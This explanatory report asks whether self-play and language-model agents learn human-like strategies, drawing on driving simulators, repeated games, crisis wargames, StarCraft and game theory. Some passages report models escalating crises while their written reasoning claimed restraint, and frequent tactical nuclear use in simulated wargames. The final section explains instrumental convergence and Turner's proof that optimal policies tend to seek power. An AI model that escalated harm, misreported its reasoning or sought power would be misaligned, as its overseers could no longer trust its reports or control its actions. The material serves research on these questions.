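Human regularisation helped Diplodocus play Diplomacy with people, but its tournament could not show how much human data the method needs. Simulated driving is a good way to find out. Drivers have their own destinations rather than a shared goal like the cooks in Overcooked, but they all do better if they share conventions about which side of the road to use and who goes first. Companies also record large amounts of human driving. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from the self-driving car company Waymo, contains 500,000 nine-second training scenes, or about 52 days of driving.

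### Gigaflow: self-play without recordings

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called Gigaflow, in which up to 150 road users share a map and one neural network controls all of them. Each road user starts at a random place and has to reach a random destination. The agents trained without any recordings of human driving and drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days.

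After 100 million simulated steps, the agents still left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward, avoided each other and sometimes managed to change lanes. They needed about 100 billion steps before every car could merge reliably when an accident blocked all but one lane of a motorway. The agents also learned to take turns where lanes join, and to turn round in several moves when something blocked the road.

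The finished policy beat the best specialised programs on three driving benchmarks. Two of these start from recorded human traffic, but a simple formula then controls the speed of the other cars, so the results are weak evidence of how the policy would drive among people. In a separate test among its own copies, all set to drive safely, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. That figure partly reflects how well the copies coordinate with one another.

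Waymo's realism score compares speeds, distances and road use in simulated traffic with those in recordings. The policy scored 0.62, higher than several models trained on human driving.

### Do the rewards contain the traffic rules?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward "minimalistic". Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine individually tuned terms in it and consider this kind of design laborious and fragile. The terms cover:

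- reaching waypoints and the destination;
- collisions;
- leaving the road;
- uncomfortable acceleration;
- following the lane's direction and staying near its centre;
- moving forward;
- reversing;
- crossing a stop line at a red light;
- time spent on the way.

The terms for destinations and collisions contain little that is specific to human custom, because anyone who drives wants to arrive without crashing. The comfort term reflects human bodies, while the terms for lane direction and red lights contain conventions.

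An agent rewarded for following the marked direction of its lane doesn't have to discover which side of the road people drive on. Gigaflow also mirrored some of its training maps, turning right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic. Its policy should therefore cope better in France than the imaginary left-side driver from the start of this report, but only because the map marks the direction of each lane.

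However, the weights on the reward terms varied at random between agents, and a few agents would even drive against traffic. The rewards also didn't specify how to merge or whom to let through, so the agents had to learn those skills through self-play.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They used similar rewards, with none for giving way at a stop line or to a pedestrian. On their map, drivers must give way at a stop line but don't always have to stop. They then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road.

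None of the encounters ended in a collision, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way, the opposite of the human rule. Hiding the stop lines from the agents changed the outcome of only one encounter, so the agents had learned to avoid each other without learning what the lines mean.

They were inconsistent with pedestrians too. They stopped for someone waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of cases. When the pedestrian was already crossing, they usually drove behind the person instead of stopping, and in 15% of cases they drove across in front.

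The agents did not always learn a rule even when they were rewarded for following it. They lost reward for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only their own lane. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers reviewed, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

These agents had networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and much less training, so a larger run might do better. However, more training with copies of itself gives an agent little reason to respect a stop line if the copies already have another reliable way to decide who goes first. So in Gigaflow, some human conventions probably entered through the rewards and maps, while the agents learned to handle traffic through self-play.

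### Adding minutes or hours of human driving

Human regularisation is another way to supply conventions, and *SPACeR* (2025) applied it to driving. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, *SPACeR*'s model of human driving was trained on the whole Waymo dataset. They wanted to know how little human driving data would be enough.

The agents received a sparse reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The reward had no terms for lanes, speed or comfort. Each agent trained for 20 billion 0.1-second steps, or about 63 years of simulated driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

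The researchers used recordings of experts driving Waymo's cars. They trained separate imitation policies on about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving. They then froze each policy and used it as the anchor for human regularisation while training a new agent from scratch by self-play. The penalty uses the Diplodocus formula with the two policies swapped, so it mainly punishes an agent for neglecting actions that people often take.

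The main test used 10,000 new scenes. The agent controlled one car, while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the agent's fault if its car was moving towards something in front of it.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
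| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. More data did not clearly reduce them further, given the reported margins of error of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. With all 52 days of data, SMART, a comparison model trained mainly by imitation, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes and arrived safely in only 65%.

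Total collisions, however, rose from 2.7% without human data to 3.9% with 10 minutes of it. With 30 minutes they fell to 2.0%, a much smaller improvement than in at-fault collisions. Every agent trained with human data also left the road about twice as often as the agent trained without it, so the share of safe arrivals barely changed with 30 minutes of data.

Collisions that were not the agent's fault (the total minus at-fault collisions) rose from 0.6% without human data to 2.5% with 10 minutes of it and 1.3% with 30 minutes. The agents trained with human data drove more slowly, so they probably spent more time in the path of recorded cars that could not brake for them.

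The increase in off-road driving may partly come from copying people. When the researchers replayed the human recordings in the simulator, the cars crossed a mapped road edge in about 1% of scenes.

### Human-like driving and safe driving

On Waymo's realism score, the agent without human data reached 0.680 and the one with 30 minutes reached 0.725. More data brought no further gain. SMART scored highest, at 0.755, although it collided more often and arrived less often than the agent with 30 minutes of data. A model can evidently reproduce the general look of human traffic and still drive worse. (Gigaflow's 0.62 is hard to compare with these scores, because Cornelisse and colleagues took their agents' starting points and destinations from the recordings.)

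The researchers also measured how far agents were from the recorded driver. Without human data, an agent was on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the driver along the route, and 2.4 metres to the side. With 30 minutes of data, these distances fell to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. The largest difference was therefore in speed. The agent without human data finished its trips in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for agents with human data.

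Discounting explains why an agent would hurry. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.68 after 3.8 seconds and 0.53 after 6.4 seconds. People don't usually value arriving 2.6 seconds earlier that highly. Some of the driving that didn't look human therefore came from the training method, much as a low discount factor probably encouraged early fighting in Dota 2.

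Slower driving could also explain part of the improvement in safety. Among at-fault collisions, the share that changed the agent's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. When all the cars were copies of the same agent, 30 minutes of human data reduced collisions from 1.0% to 0.2%. Copies already share conventions, so a better understanding of human drivers cannot explain this gain.

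A fairer measure of compatibility is how much worse an agent does among recorded human drivers than among copies of itself. The at-fault collision rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher among human drivers for agents trained without human data, and close to 0.2 points higher for agents trained with it. This suggests that the human data did more than slow the agents down.

### Recorded cars do not react

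The main weakness of the test is that the recorded cars cannot respond. The agent may pull out in front of another car, expecting it to slow down. A human driver might do so, but the recorded car keeps going and hits the agent or forces it to swerve. An agent trained among copies of itself, which do respond, may fail this test because it relies on cooperation, even if its expectations about people are reasonable.

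Agents can also become too specialised in avoiding recorded cars. Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents directly against the recordings. These agents caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of scenes with recorded cars, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves.

The researchers repeated the comparison on 200 difficult scenes, chosen because the recorded paths crossed often. They also ran these scenes with cars that follow a fixed path and adjust their speed to the car ahead:

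| Other cars | At-fault collisions, no human data | At-fault collisions, 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat recorded movements | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| React by a simple rule | 3.8% | 2.8% |

Human data helped less when the other cars reacted, and the agents arrived safely in about 89% of these scenes with or without it. But those cars followed a simple rule, so a trial like the ones in Overcooked, with people controlling some of the cars, would be a much better test of whether the agents can share a road with human drivers.

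The agents also had human information beyond the 30 minutes. Even the agent trained "without human data" used scenes with starting positions and destinations taken from recordings. Starting in the correct lane, facing the right way, with a destination a few seconds ahead, gives an agent a strong hint about which side of the road to use.

With 30 minutes of human driving but only 10 training scenes, the agent caused collisions in 14% of the tests. Increasing the number of scenes to 50,000 reduced this to 0.7%. At nine seconds each, those scenes come from about 125 hours of recordings, although the agents used only the maps and positions, not the driving. Such information is easier to collect than good examples of driving, but it still reflects how people use roads.

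The experiment also left out many traffic rules. The agents could see lanes, road edges and other road users, but not traffic lights or stop signs, so the experiment did not measure how much human data an agent would need to learn to obey them.

### What half an hour of driving added

The imitation policy trained on 30 minutes of human driving arrived safely in 37% of scenes when used alone. The agent trained by self-play alone did so in 96.7%, and the agent that combined the two did so in 96.8%. Nearly all the skill therefore came from self-play, and the human data mainly changed how the agent used that skill.

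During training, agents with and without the penalty became about equally good at reaching their destinations, but those without it moved steadily further from the imitation policy's choices. There were evidently many competent ways to drive, and the reward alone did not keep the agents close to the human ones.

This also helps to explain why so little data was enough. A network that learns to drive only by imitation needs a great many examples, because it has to see what to do at every bend and near miss. A few hundred short clips can show roughly how fast people drive and how much room they leave, and the agent can then learn through self-play to drive safely within those habits. More data raised the imitation policy's safe arrivals from 37% with 30 minutes to 67% with 30 hours, but it hardly changed the final agent. For the habits this experiment could measure, half an hour of data was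 nearly enough to lead the agent to a human way of driving rather than one of the others that worked.

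## Language models: agents that begin with human text

The driving agents needed only half an hour of human recordings because they learned nearly everything else through self-play. Language models start with far more human material. They learn to predict text that includes poker manuals, StarCraft forums and decades of research on game theory. If such a model opens a game as an expert would, it may be recalling what experts have written.

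A model can also describe a good strategy without following it. It might write that a StarCraft player should invest in workers, but spend all its own money on soldiers when it plays. A model's written advice about a game, its play and what it learns from further training on that game are therefore separate matters. Only the further training is comparable to the training of AlphaZero or OpenAI Five.

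### Cooperating and taking turns

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play 1,224 ten-round games against one another. The models were GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all now several generations old. To make recall harder, the researchers called the two choices F and J and described little more than the payoffs.

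One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 8 points each, and two defectors get 5 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 points and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does.

GPT-4 started by cooperating but never cooperated again after its opponent defected once. This unforgiving strategy did well at this game. If the opponent defects in the first round and cooperates in the other nine, GPT-4 scores 90 points. Returning to cooperation would have earned it only 72 but raised the two players' combined total from 100 to 154. Constant defection is also the equilibrium when both players know which round is the last.

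When told that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again, as people had in earlier experiments. But it did not adjust its play when the chance of another round changed, though people often cooperate more when they are likely to meet again.

GPT-4 did worse in a game traditionally called the battle of the sexes. Two players want to do something together but prefer different activities. If they choose the same one, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Otherwise both get nothing. People often settle on taking turns, which earns each player 85 points over ten rounds. When paired with a program that took turns, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. They matched in only half the rounds, so GPT-4 earned 50 points.

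GPT-4 was much better at predicting the program's moves than at responding to them. When asked to predict the program's next move, it got the alternation right from the fifth round on, but it still chose its own favourite. It adopted the human convention of taking turns only when the researchers had it predict the program's move before each choice.

The researchers then recruited 195 people to play both games with GPT-4. People coordinated more often with the version that predicted their move before choosing its own, and were more likely to think it was human. In the prisoner's dilemma, this version led to slightly more mutual cooperation but no clear change in people's scores. Nobody played with another person, so the experiment tested how well GPT-4 plays with people, not how closely its choices match theirs.

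### Models with different styles

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which each match had a fixed probability p of ending after every round, so players did not know which round would be the last. Players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 point each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 points and the other player got 0.

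One opponent, Grim Trigger, cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the match. A match lasts 1/p rounds on average, if we ignore the tournaments' limit of 30 rounds. Against Grim Trigger, a player who always cooperates therefore earns 3/p on average, while one who always defects earns

5 + (1 − p)/p

Cooperation earns more than defection when p is below 50%. With p = 10%, cooperation earns 30 points and defection earns 14. With p = 75%, cooperation earns 4 and defection about 5.3.

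Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions. The models played against one another and ten classic strategies, and players that did well in one phase became more common in the next. When a match had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost every time, as theory recommends. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in all but 5 of its 194 decisions and was eliminated.

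The last tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, with p back at 10%. The table shows how often each model cooperated in the round after only one player had defected:

| Model | After the opponent defected | After the model defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 15.9% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros call these styles "strategic fingerprints". GPT-4o mini was more forgiving than Gemini in every tournament with these versions, but how often each model forgave depended heavily on its opponents. In an earlier tournament with the same p, GPT-4o mini returned to cooperation after an opponent's defection only 15.5% of the time, about a third of its later rate.

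The styles may also depend more on the model version than on the developer. GPT-4 was unforgiving in the games run by Akata and colleagues, while GPT-4o mini, from the same company, was trusting to its own detriment in those run by Payne and Alloui-Cros. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different rules and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of their main conditions only once.

They argue that the models were reasoning and not just recalling the literature, because the matches had uncertain endings and unfamiliar opponents. This probably rules out copying a particular match, but not recalling general advice, since the effect of a match's expected length on cooperation is a standard topic in game theory. Still, shared training text alone cannot explain the models' styles, because they were presumably all trained on text about this topic and yet played differently from one another.

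The models' explanations were an unreliable guide to their play. GPT-4o mini once mentioned the relevant fact, a 75% chance that the match would end, but drew the wrong conclusion from it and cooperated because "this could foster trust".

No people took part in these tournaments, and without human data to compare, we cannot tell which of the three styles is closest to how people play. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that studies of open-source models often lack a direct comparison with human data and treat each decision as isolated.

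### Matching the average but not the variety

A model that matches the human average may still not play like people. Suppose half of a group always cooperates and the other half always defects. A model that chooses at random in every round has the same average cooperation rate, but no one in the group plays like that.

More often, models' answers vary too little. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes a model that reproduced the numbers people chose most often in an experiment, 33, 50 and 66, but gave other answers much less often than people did. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that models often look human in aggregate, but that more capable models are more deterministic. A more capable model could therefore imitate a group of people less accurately.

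### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares language models with national security experts on the same fictional crisis. The 214 experts played in 48 teams as advisers to the US president. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. Each team first recommends a response and decides how the navy may use a new AI-controlled weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the team plans what to do next.

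The researchers designed the game to have no best choice, so skill alone would not lead experts and models to the same decisions. They gave the same material to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each game, a single model simulated a whole team, including its discussion. Each model played 80 games in the main comparison.

Teams could choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5 and the experts did not differ significantly in how often they chose 16 of them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This is a loose standard for a match, because a small sample can hide a real difference. Still, the more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions, which would make sense if they were also more deterministic.

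The models were more aggressive than the experts in some choices and less aggressive in others. In the first part, all three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to use the new weapon, though only to select targets. After the accident, all three models favoured increasing arms production.

Lamparth and colleagues also checked whether a team's first response predicted its second:

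| Players | Aggressive after an aggressive first response | Aggressive after a de-escalating first response |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

Experts who had first tried to calm the situation avoided aggressive actions about a third of the time after the accident. GPT-4o avoided them 14% of the time in the same position, while GPT-4 was close to the experts. The margins of error are wide.

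The clearest difference was that the models' behavior varied less than that of the human players. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the models' choices. Their simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told them to argue. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony".

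Longer simulated discussions also led the models to make more aggressive choices. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but tended to make GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts. How closely a model matches human choices can therefore depend on its instructions.

### Newer models in crisis games

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, tested more recent models on four simulations from university courses. Three dealt with international tensions and one with a wildfire in the United States. Groups of students each played a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The models received the same briefings and options. The table shows how often they chose the same action as the students:

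| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. Four models clearly did better than that in the first round, but none did in the second.

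Solopova and colleagues suggest that the models and students began with similar rules of thumb and then reacted differently to events. The mix of scenarios probably also explains part of the drop, since the wildfire simulation, which produced the highest agreement, had only one round. The students were not experts. The study also does not compare several groups playing the same role, so we don't know how often two groups of people would agree.

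Every model's actions became more severe from one round to the next. Gemini and Claude escalated the most, while the students escalated moderately. But the models' explanations for their choices were mostly about stability, cooperation and reducing risk, which suggested less escalation than actually occurred.

Many recent simulations have no human players. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, though full-scale nuclear war was rare. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) objects that such games reveal little about a nuclear conflict under human control. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which covers 3,604 games about a dispute over Greenland, acknowledges that comparing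 the models with people would require people to play the same game.

### Attack and economy in long games

Language models that play StarCraft II usually receive a good deal of strategy from their designers. The game manual in *DSGBench* (2025) lists openings that include an economic one, a quick attack and a defensive build-up. A model that is given this manual and switches from attacking to building its economy did not discover either strategy itself.

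*Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) describes an agent that received expert tactics in its instructions. It first trained basic ground soldiers, which could fend off an early attack. Between four and six minutes into the game, it switched to a plan for building Carriers, large flying ships that need a much stronger economy. This looks like the human progression from early defense to more powerful units, but the experts had already described that progression in the agent's instructions.

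Without a lasting plan, a model can fail to build an economy. According to *JEV-Star* (2026), a program that picks one affordable action after another may never save enough money to expand. It can buy a soldier now, but to buy a new base it must first pass up many soldiers. The effect resembles that of a low discount factor, but the cause is difficulty sticking to a plan rather than how the agent values future rewards.

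JEV-Star therefore splits the work between two models. A fast model chooses the actions, while GPT-6 sets goals, spending priorities and conditions for attacking or retreating. The pair won two games against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat. These wins suggest that GPT-6 can supply a workable long-term strategy, but they don't show where the strategy came from. GPT-6's training data very likely included text about StarCraft.

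A better test would vary the opponent. The game's built-in opponents can follow different styles, including a rush and a "macro" style that puts the economy first (*LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, 2026). Researchers could withhold all advice and count how many workers and soldiers a model builds against each style. A model that only recites a standard opening would build about the same number of each against every opponent.

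In Diplomacy, language models can negotiate in English from the start. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a system that lets any language model play the full game with negotiation. The study tested 16 models and had selected models play France in 20 games against the same opponents. A model's score combines how long it survives, how many supply centres it holds and how early it wins. The score doesn't measure whether the model makes or breaks alliances as people do. The system also records relationships between players and the types of orders they give, which would be more useful for a comparison with human games.

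A high score on most game benchmarks is good evidence of skill, but not of a human-like strategy. *Orak* (2025) rates StarCraft II agents by their win rate. ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, scores whether an agent solves them and how efficiently. Two players can solve a puzzle in the same number of moves, one by working out the rule and the other by a lucky search.

### Training language models by self-play

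Self-play gives a language model experience beyond the human text it was trained on. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to train models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move and received a sparse reward.

The two sides of a game may not have equal chances, as in Kuhn poker. Liu and colleagues therefore judged each result against the recent average for the same game and seat:

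advantage = result − average result for that game and seat

Training then uses this advantage in place of the raw result. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 200 training steps, and their results on other tasks got worse.

The researchers then tested the trained models on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table shows average scores:

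| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play on three simple games improved mathematical performance, even though the training included no mathematics. But only the three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, made large gains. The other two models gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may therefore have mostly brought out abilities that the base models had already acquired from text.

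The game results also suggest that the small Qwen model could have learned much of what it gained without playing the games. Before self-play training, it won 21.5% of its Kuhn poker games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, fewer than a program that moved at random (31.3%). Training on all three games raised its average win rate across six games from 18.7% to 59.5%, but a model with ordinary instruction training and no self-play reached 57.6%.

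Liu and colleagues looked for habits of reasoning that carried over from games to mathematics. They used another language model, GPT-4.1, to label these habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematical solutions. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. They calculated expected values, the average results of uncertain choices, in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. The models may not have learned case analysis from the games, because mathematical texts also contain a great deal of it.

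Transfer to new games was uneven. In contests between models each trained on a single game, the poker model won 91.7% of its games of Pig Dice, a game of chance it had not trained on, and the negotiation model won 1.1%. The gap may reflect a large benefit from learning about probability in poker, but it is a poor guide to how well the two models would do against other opponents, since both won more than 98% of their Pig Dice games against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

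The models' written reasoning in poker was not always sound either. In one example, a model holding the jack correctly worked out that calling a bet would lose 2 chips and folding only 1. In another, it considered bluffing with the jack to "exploit their aggressive calling pattern". The phrase sounds like a poker player's, but the reasoning is backwards, because the jack can win only if the opponent folds.

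Kuhn poker would allow a much stricter test, because the second player has only one correct rate for bluffing with the jack. The main results of *SPIRAL* are win rates, which cannot show whether the models learned to bluff at that rate.

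## What the cases share and what can be predicted

The table below compares the cases on the four tests of likeness. A dash means that nobody ran the test or it does not apply, for example because the game has no partners.

| Case | Type of game | Starting point | Same strategies? | Same order? | Same concepts? | Plays alongside people? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | Two players, zero-sum | Human recordings | Largely | Loosely | – | – | Good on strength, weak on discovery |
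| Dota 2 | Two teams, zero-sum | Random play, human-designed rewards | Largely | Partly | – | Apparently | Good on strength, descriptive on style |
| Generals.io (2026 agent) | Two players, zero-sum | Random play, reward only for the result | – | – | Few found | – | Good on strength, very little on style |
| Go | Two players, zero-sum | Rules alone | About half of moves | No | Partly | – | Strong |
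| Chess | Two players, zero-sum | Rules alone | Common openings | Partly | Many | – | Strong |
| Nim | Two players, zero-sum | Rules alone | Not on larger boards | – | No | – | Exact, but from small networks |
| Poker and Stratego | Mostly two players, zero-sum | Rules alone | Bluffing, but at different rates | – | – | – | Mostly from the programs' makers |
| Hide-and-seek | Two teams, zero-sum | Random play | Tool use, plus exploits | – | Apparently not | – | Good on stages, no human games |
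| Capture the flag | Two teams, competitive | Random play, rewards for events | Some | – | Some | Yes | Good |
| Hanabi and Overcooked | Cooperative | Random play | Often not | – | – | Badly after ordinary self-play | Good, but from small human trials |
| Diplomacy | Seven players, mixed interests | Self-play, with or without human data | With human data | – | – | With human data | Good |
| Driving | Mixed interests | Self-play, with or without human data | More so with human data | – | Often not | Probably better with human data | Good, but no live human drivers |
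| Language models | Various | Human text | On average, with less variety | – | – | Sometimes | Uneven, many older models |

None of these agents clearly passes all four tests. The column on order is nearly empty, although the comparisons with human players in StarCraft II and Dota 2 were largely about order. Only Go and chess have both a long human record and a published timeline of what the program learned, and in both games the program's order differed from the human one in important ways.

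### Five explanations of likeness

An agent may resemble people because of the game's structure, human data, human knowledge built into the reward, or the order in which things are easiest to learn. The resemblance may also come from the labels observers choose. The next table lists the cases that best distinguish each pair of explanations.

| Explanations | Cases to compare | What the comparison favours |
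|---|---|---|
| Structure or human data | Driving agents with and without half an hour of recordings | Structure for safe arrival, human data for speed |
| Structure or reward | The 2025 Generals.io agent with and without shaped rewards | The reward, for economic play |
| Structure or ease of learning | Nim and Stratego | Ease of learning, since agents found bluffing but missed Nim's perfect strategy |
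| Structure or labels | Transfer tests in capture the flag and hide-and-seek | A real skill in fetching flags, but perhaps only a label for "shelter building" |
| Human data or reward | Driving agents with half an hour of recordings and Gigaflow's agents | Neither, since both can supply human customs |
| Human data or ease of learning | AlphaStar and TStarBot1 | Ease of learning, since TStarBot1 rushed without recordings |
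| Human data or labels | Diplomacy agents with and without human regularisation | Human data, which changed results as well as descriptions |
| Reward or ease of learning | Hide-and-seek and capture the flag | Ease of learning, since hide-and-seek had clear stages without rewards for tool use |
| Reward or labels | The same two Generals.io agents | The reward, since anyone can count captured castles |
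| Ease of learning or labels | Chess and Go | Ease of learning in chess, where measurements and an expert agreed on much of the order |

Some of these comparisons isolate the effect of human data much better than others. The driving experiment changed only that data, so its result is fairly clear. AlphaStar and TStarBot1 came from different companies and differed in almost everything, so comparing them shows only that early rushing does not require human recordings.

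The structure of the game or environment generally seems to explain human-like play best when one strategy clearly beats the others. When several strategies work about equally well, human data and the reward have more influence.

### Why styles may vary most at middling skill

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind propose that the games people enjoy share a structure shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The shape is widest at middling skill. It narrows towards the highest levels, where skill matters more than style, and at the very bottom, because losing to everyone takes deliberate effort.

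In the simplest version, a game's strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so circles occur only within a layer. The layers grow wider up to a certain level of skill and then narrower again.

Real games are not this tidy, so Czarnecki and colleagues group strategies by Nash clustering. They find an equilibrium of the whole game and put every strategy it uses into the first cluster. They then remove those strategies, find an equilibrium of what is left, and repeat. A cluster's position in the sequence measures skill, and its size measures the amount of circling at that level.

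For example, suppose we add two strategies to rock-paper-scissors, one that beats all the others and one that loses to all the others. The one that always wins forms the first cluster, rock, paper and scissors form the second, and the one that always loses forms the third. The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, so the game has a small version of the spinning-top shape, widest in the middle.

The researchers also prove that many games contain long circles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next. Two players could use their early moves as a code to tell each other which strategy they are following, then consult a prearranged table to see who should lose on purpose. If each player can send n bits before the result is settled, the table can arrange at least 2ⁿ such strategies (rounded down) in one circle. For noughts and crosses, n is about 5.58, which gives 47 strategies. For Go, n is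 at least 1,000. Nobody would normally play like this, so the proof shows that long circles exist, but not that agents meet them in training.

The experiments covered nine games:

- noughts and crosses, and a version in which completing a line loses;
- Connect Four;
- Hex on a 3 × 3 board;
- Go and Quoridor, each on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards;
- StarCraft II, using the agents from AlphaStar's league.

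For the board games, the researchers built about 1,000 players per game from search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose. All nine games showed the expected shape, but some games that mathematicians designed for study did not. In Blotto, players divide a fixed number of soldiers among several battlefields. The clusters keep growing as play improves, because a strong player has to be unpredictable about where the soldiers go. Kuhn poker looked similar.

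The researchers then tested how many opponents an agent needs. They started with a small population of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with a new player that beat the population on average, always choosing the weakest such player to make progress difficult. Small populations kept cycling through the same strategies. Populations above a certain size, which depended on the game, reached the strongest strategy in almost all experiments. No population was large enough in a purely cyclical game, while a single opponent was enough in a game without cycles.

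This suggests that an agent starting with random play will probably pass through a stage where many styles are possible and each has a counter. Separate training runs should therefore differ most at intermediate strength and become more alike near the highest level of play. A switch from rushing to economic play halfway through training may only replace one style with another without making the agent stronger overall, while the same switch near the highest level is more likely to be an improvement. An agent that first imitates good human players starts beyond the stage with the most possible styles and should need fewer opponents to keep improving.

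Strong agents can still play differently. Separate AlphaZero training runs ended with different defences to the same chess opening, and even on a 3 × 3 Go board the strongest cluster contained several strategies. The theory concerns which strategies beat which, so it does not rule out several equally strong styles.

The theory also covers only two-sided zero-sum games, which leaves out Hanabi, Overcooked and driving. Most of the tests used search programs instead of learning agents, and tiny boards. The StarCraft II data describe AlphaStar's league better than the game itself. If the researchers could sample weak strategies more evenly, they would expect the game to show only the upper half of the spinning top.

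Very strong programs may not be as close to the top as they seem. KataGo easily beats amateur Go players, amateurs beat the program that attacks KataGo, and that program beats KataGo. These three form a cycle, so in the simplest version of the theory KataGo would share a layer with amateurs.

### What very different goals have in common

Economic play could also be common because resources help with almost any goal. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

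Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They keep the environment fixed and ask which actions are best under most of the rewards a designer might choose. Suppose going left leads to one final position, A, and going right gives a choice between B and C. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these positions in six ways. Four of them put the 3 on B or C, so going right is best in two thirds of the assignments.

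The general proof works by swapping labels. If the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, then every reward that favours left has a relabelled version that favours right. Among the relabelled versions of any reward, at least as many therefore favour right as favour left, and more do if right has useful extra options.

Turner and colleagues also define the power of a position as how well an agent can do from there on average, over many possible rewards:

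power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

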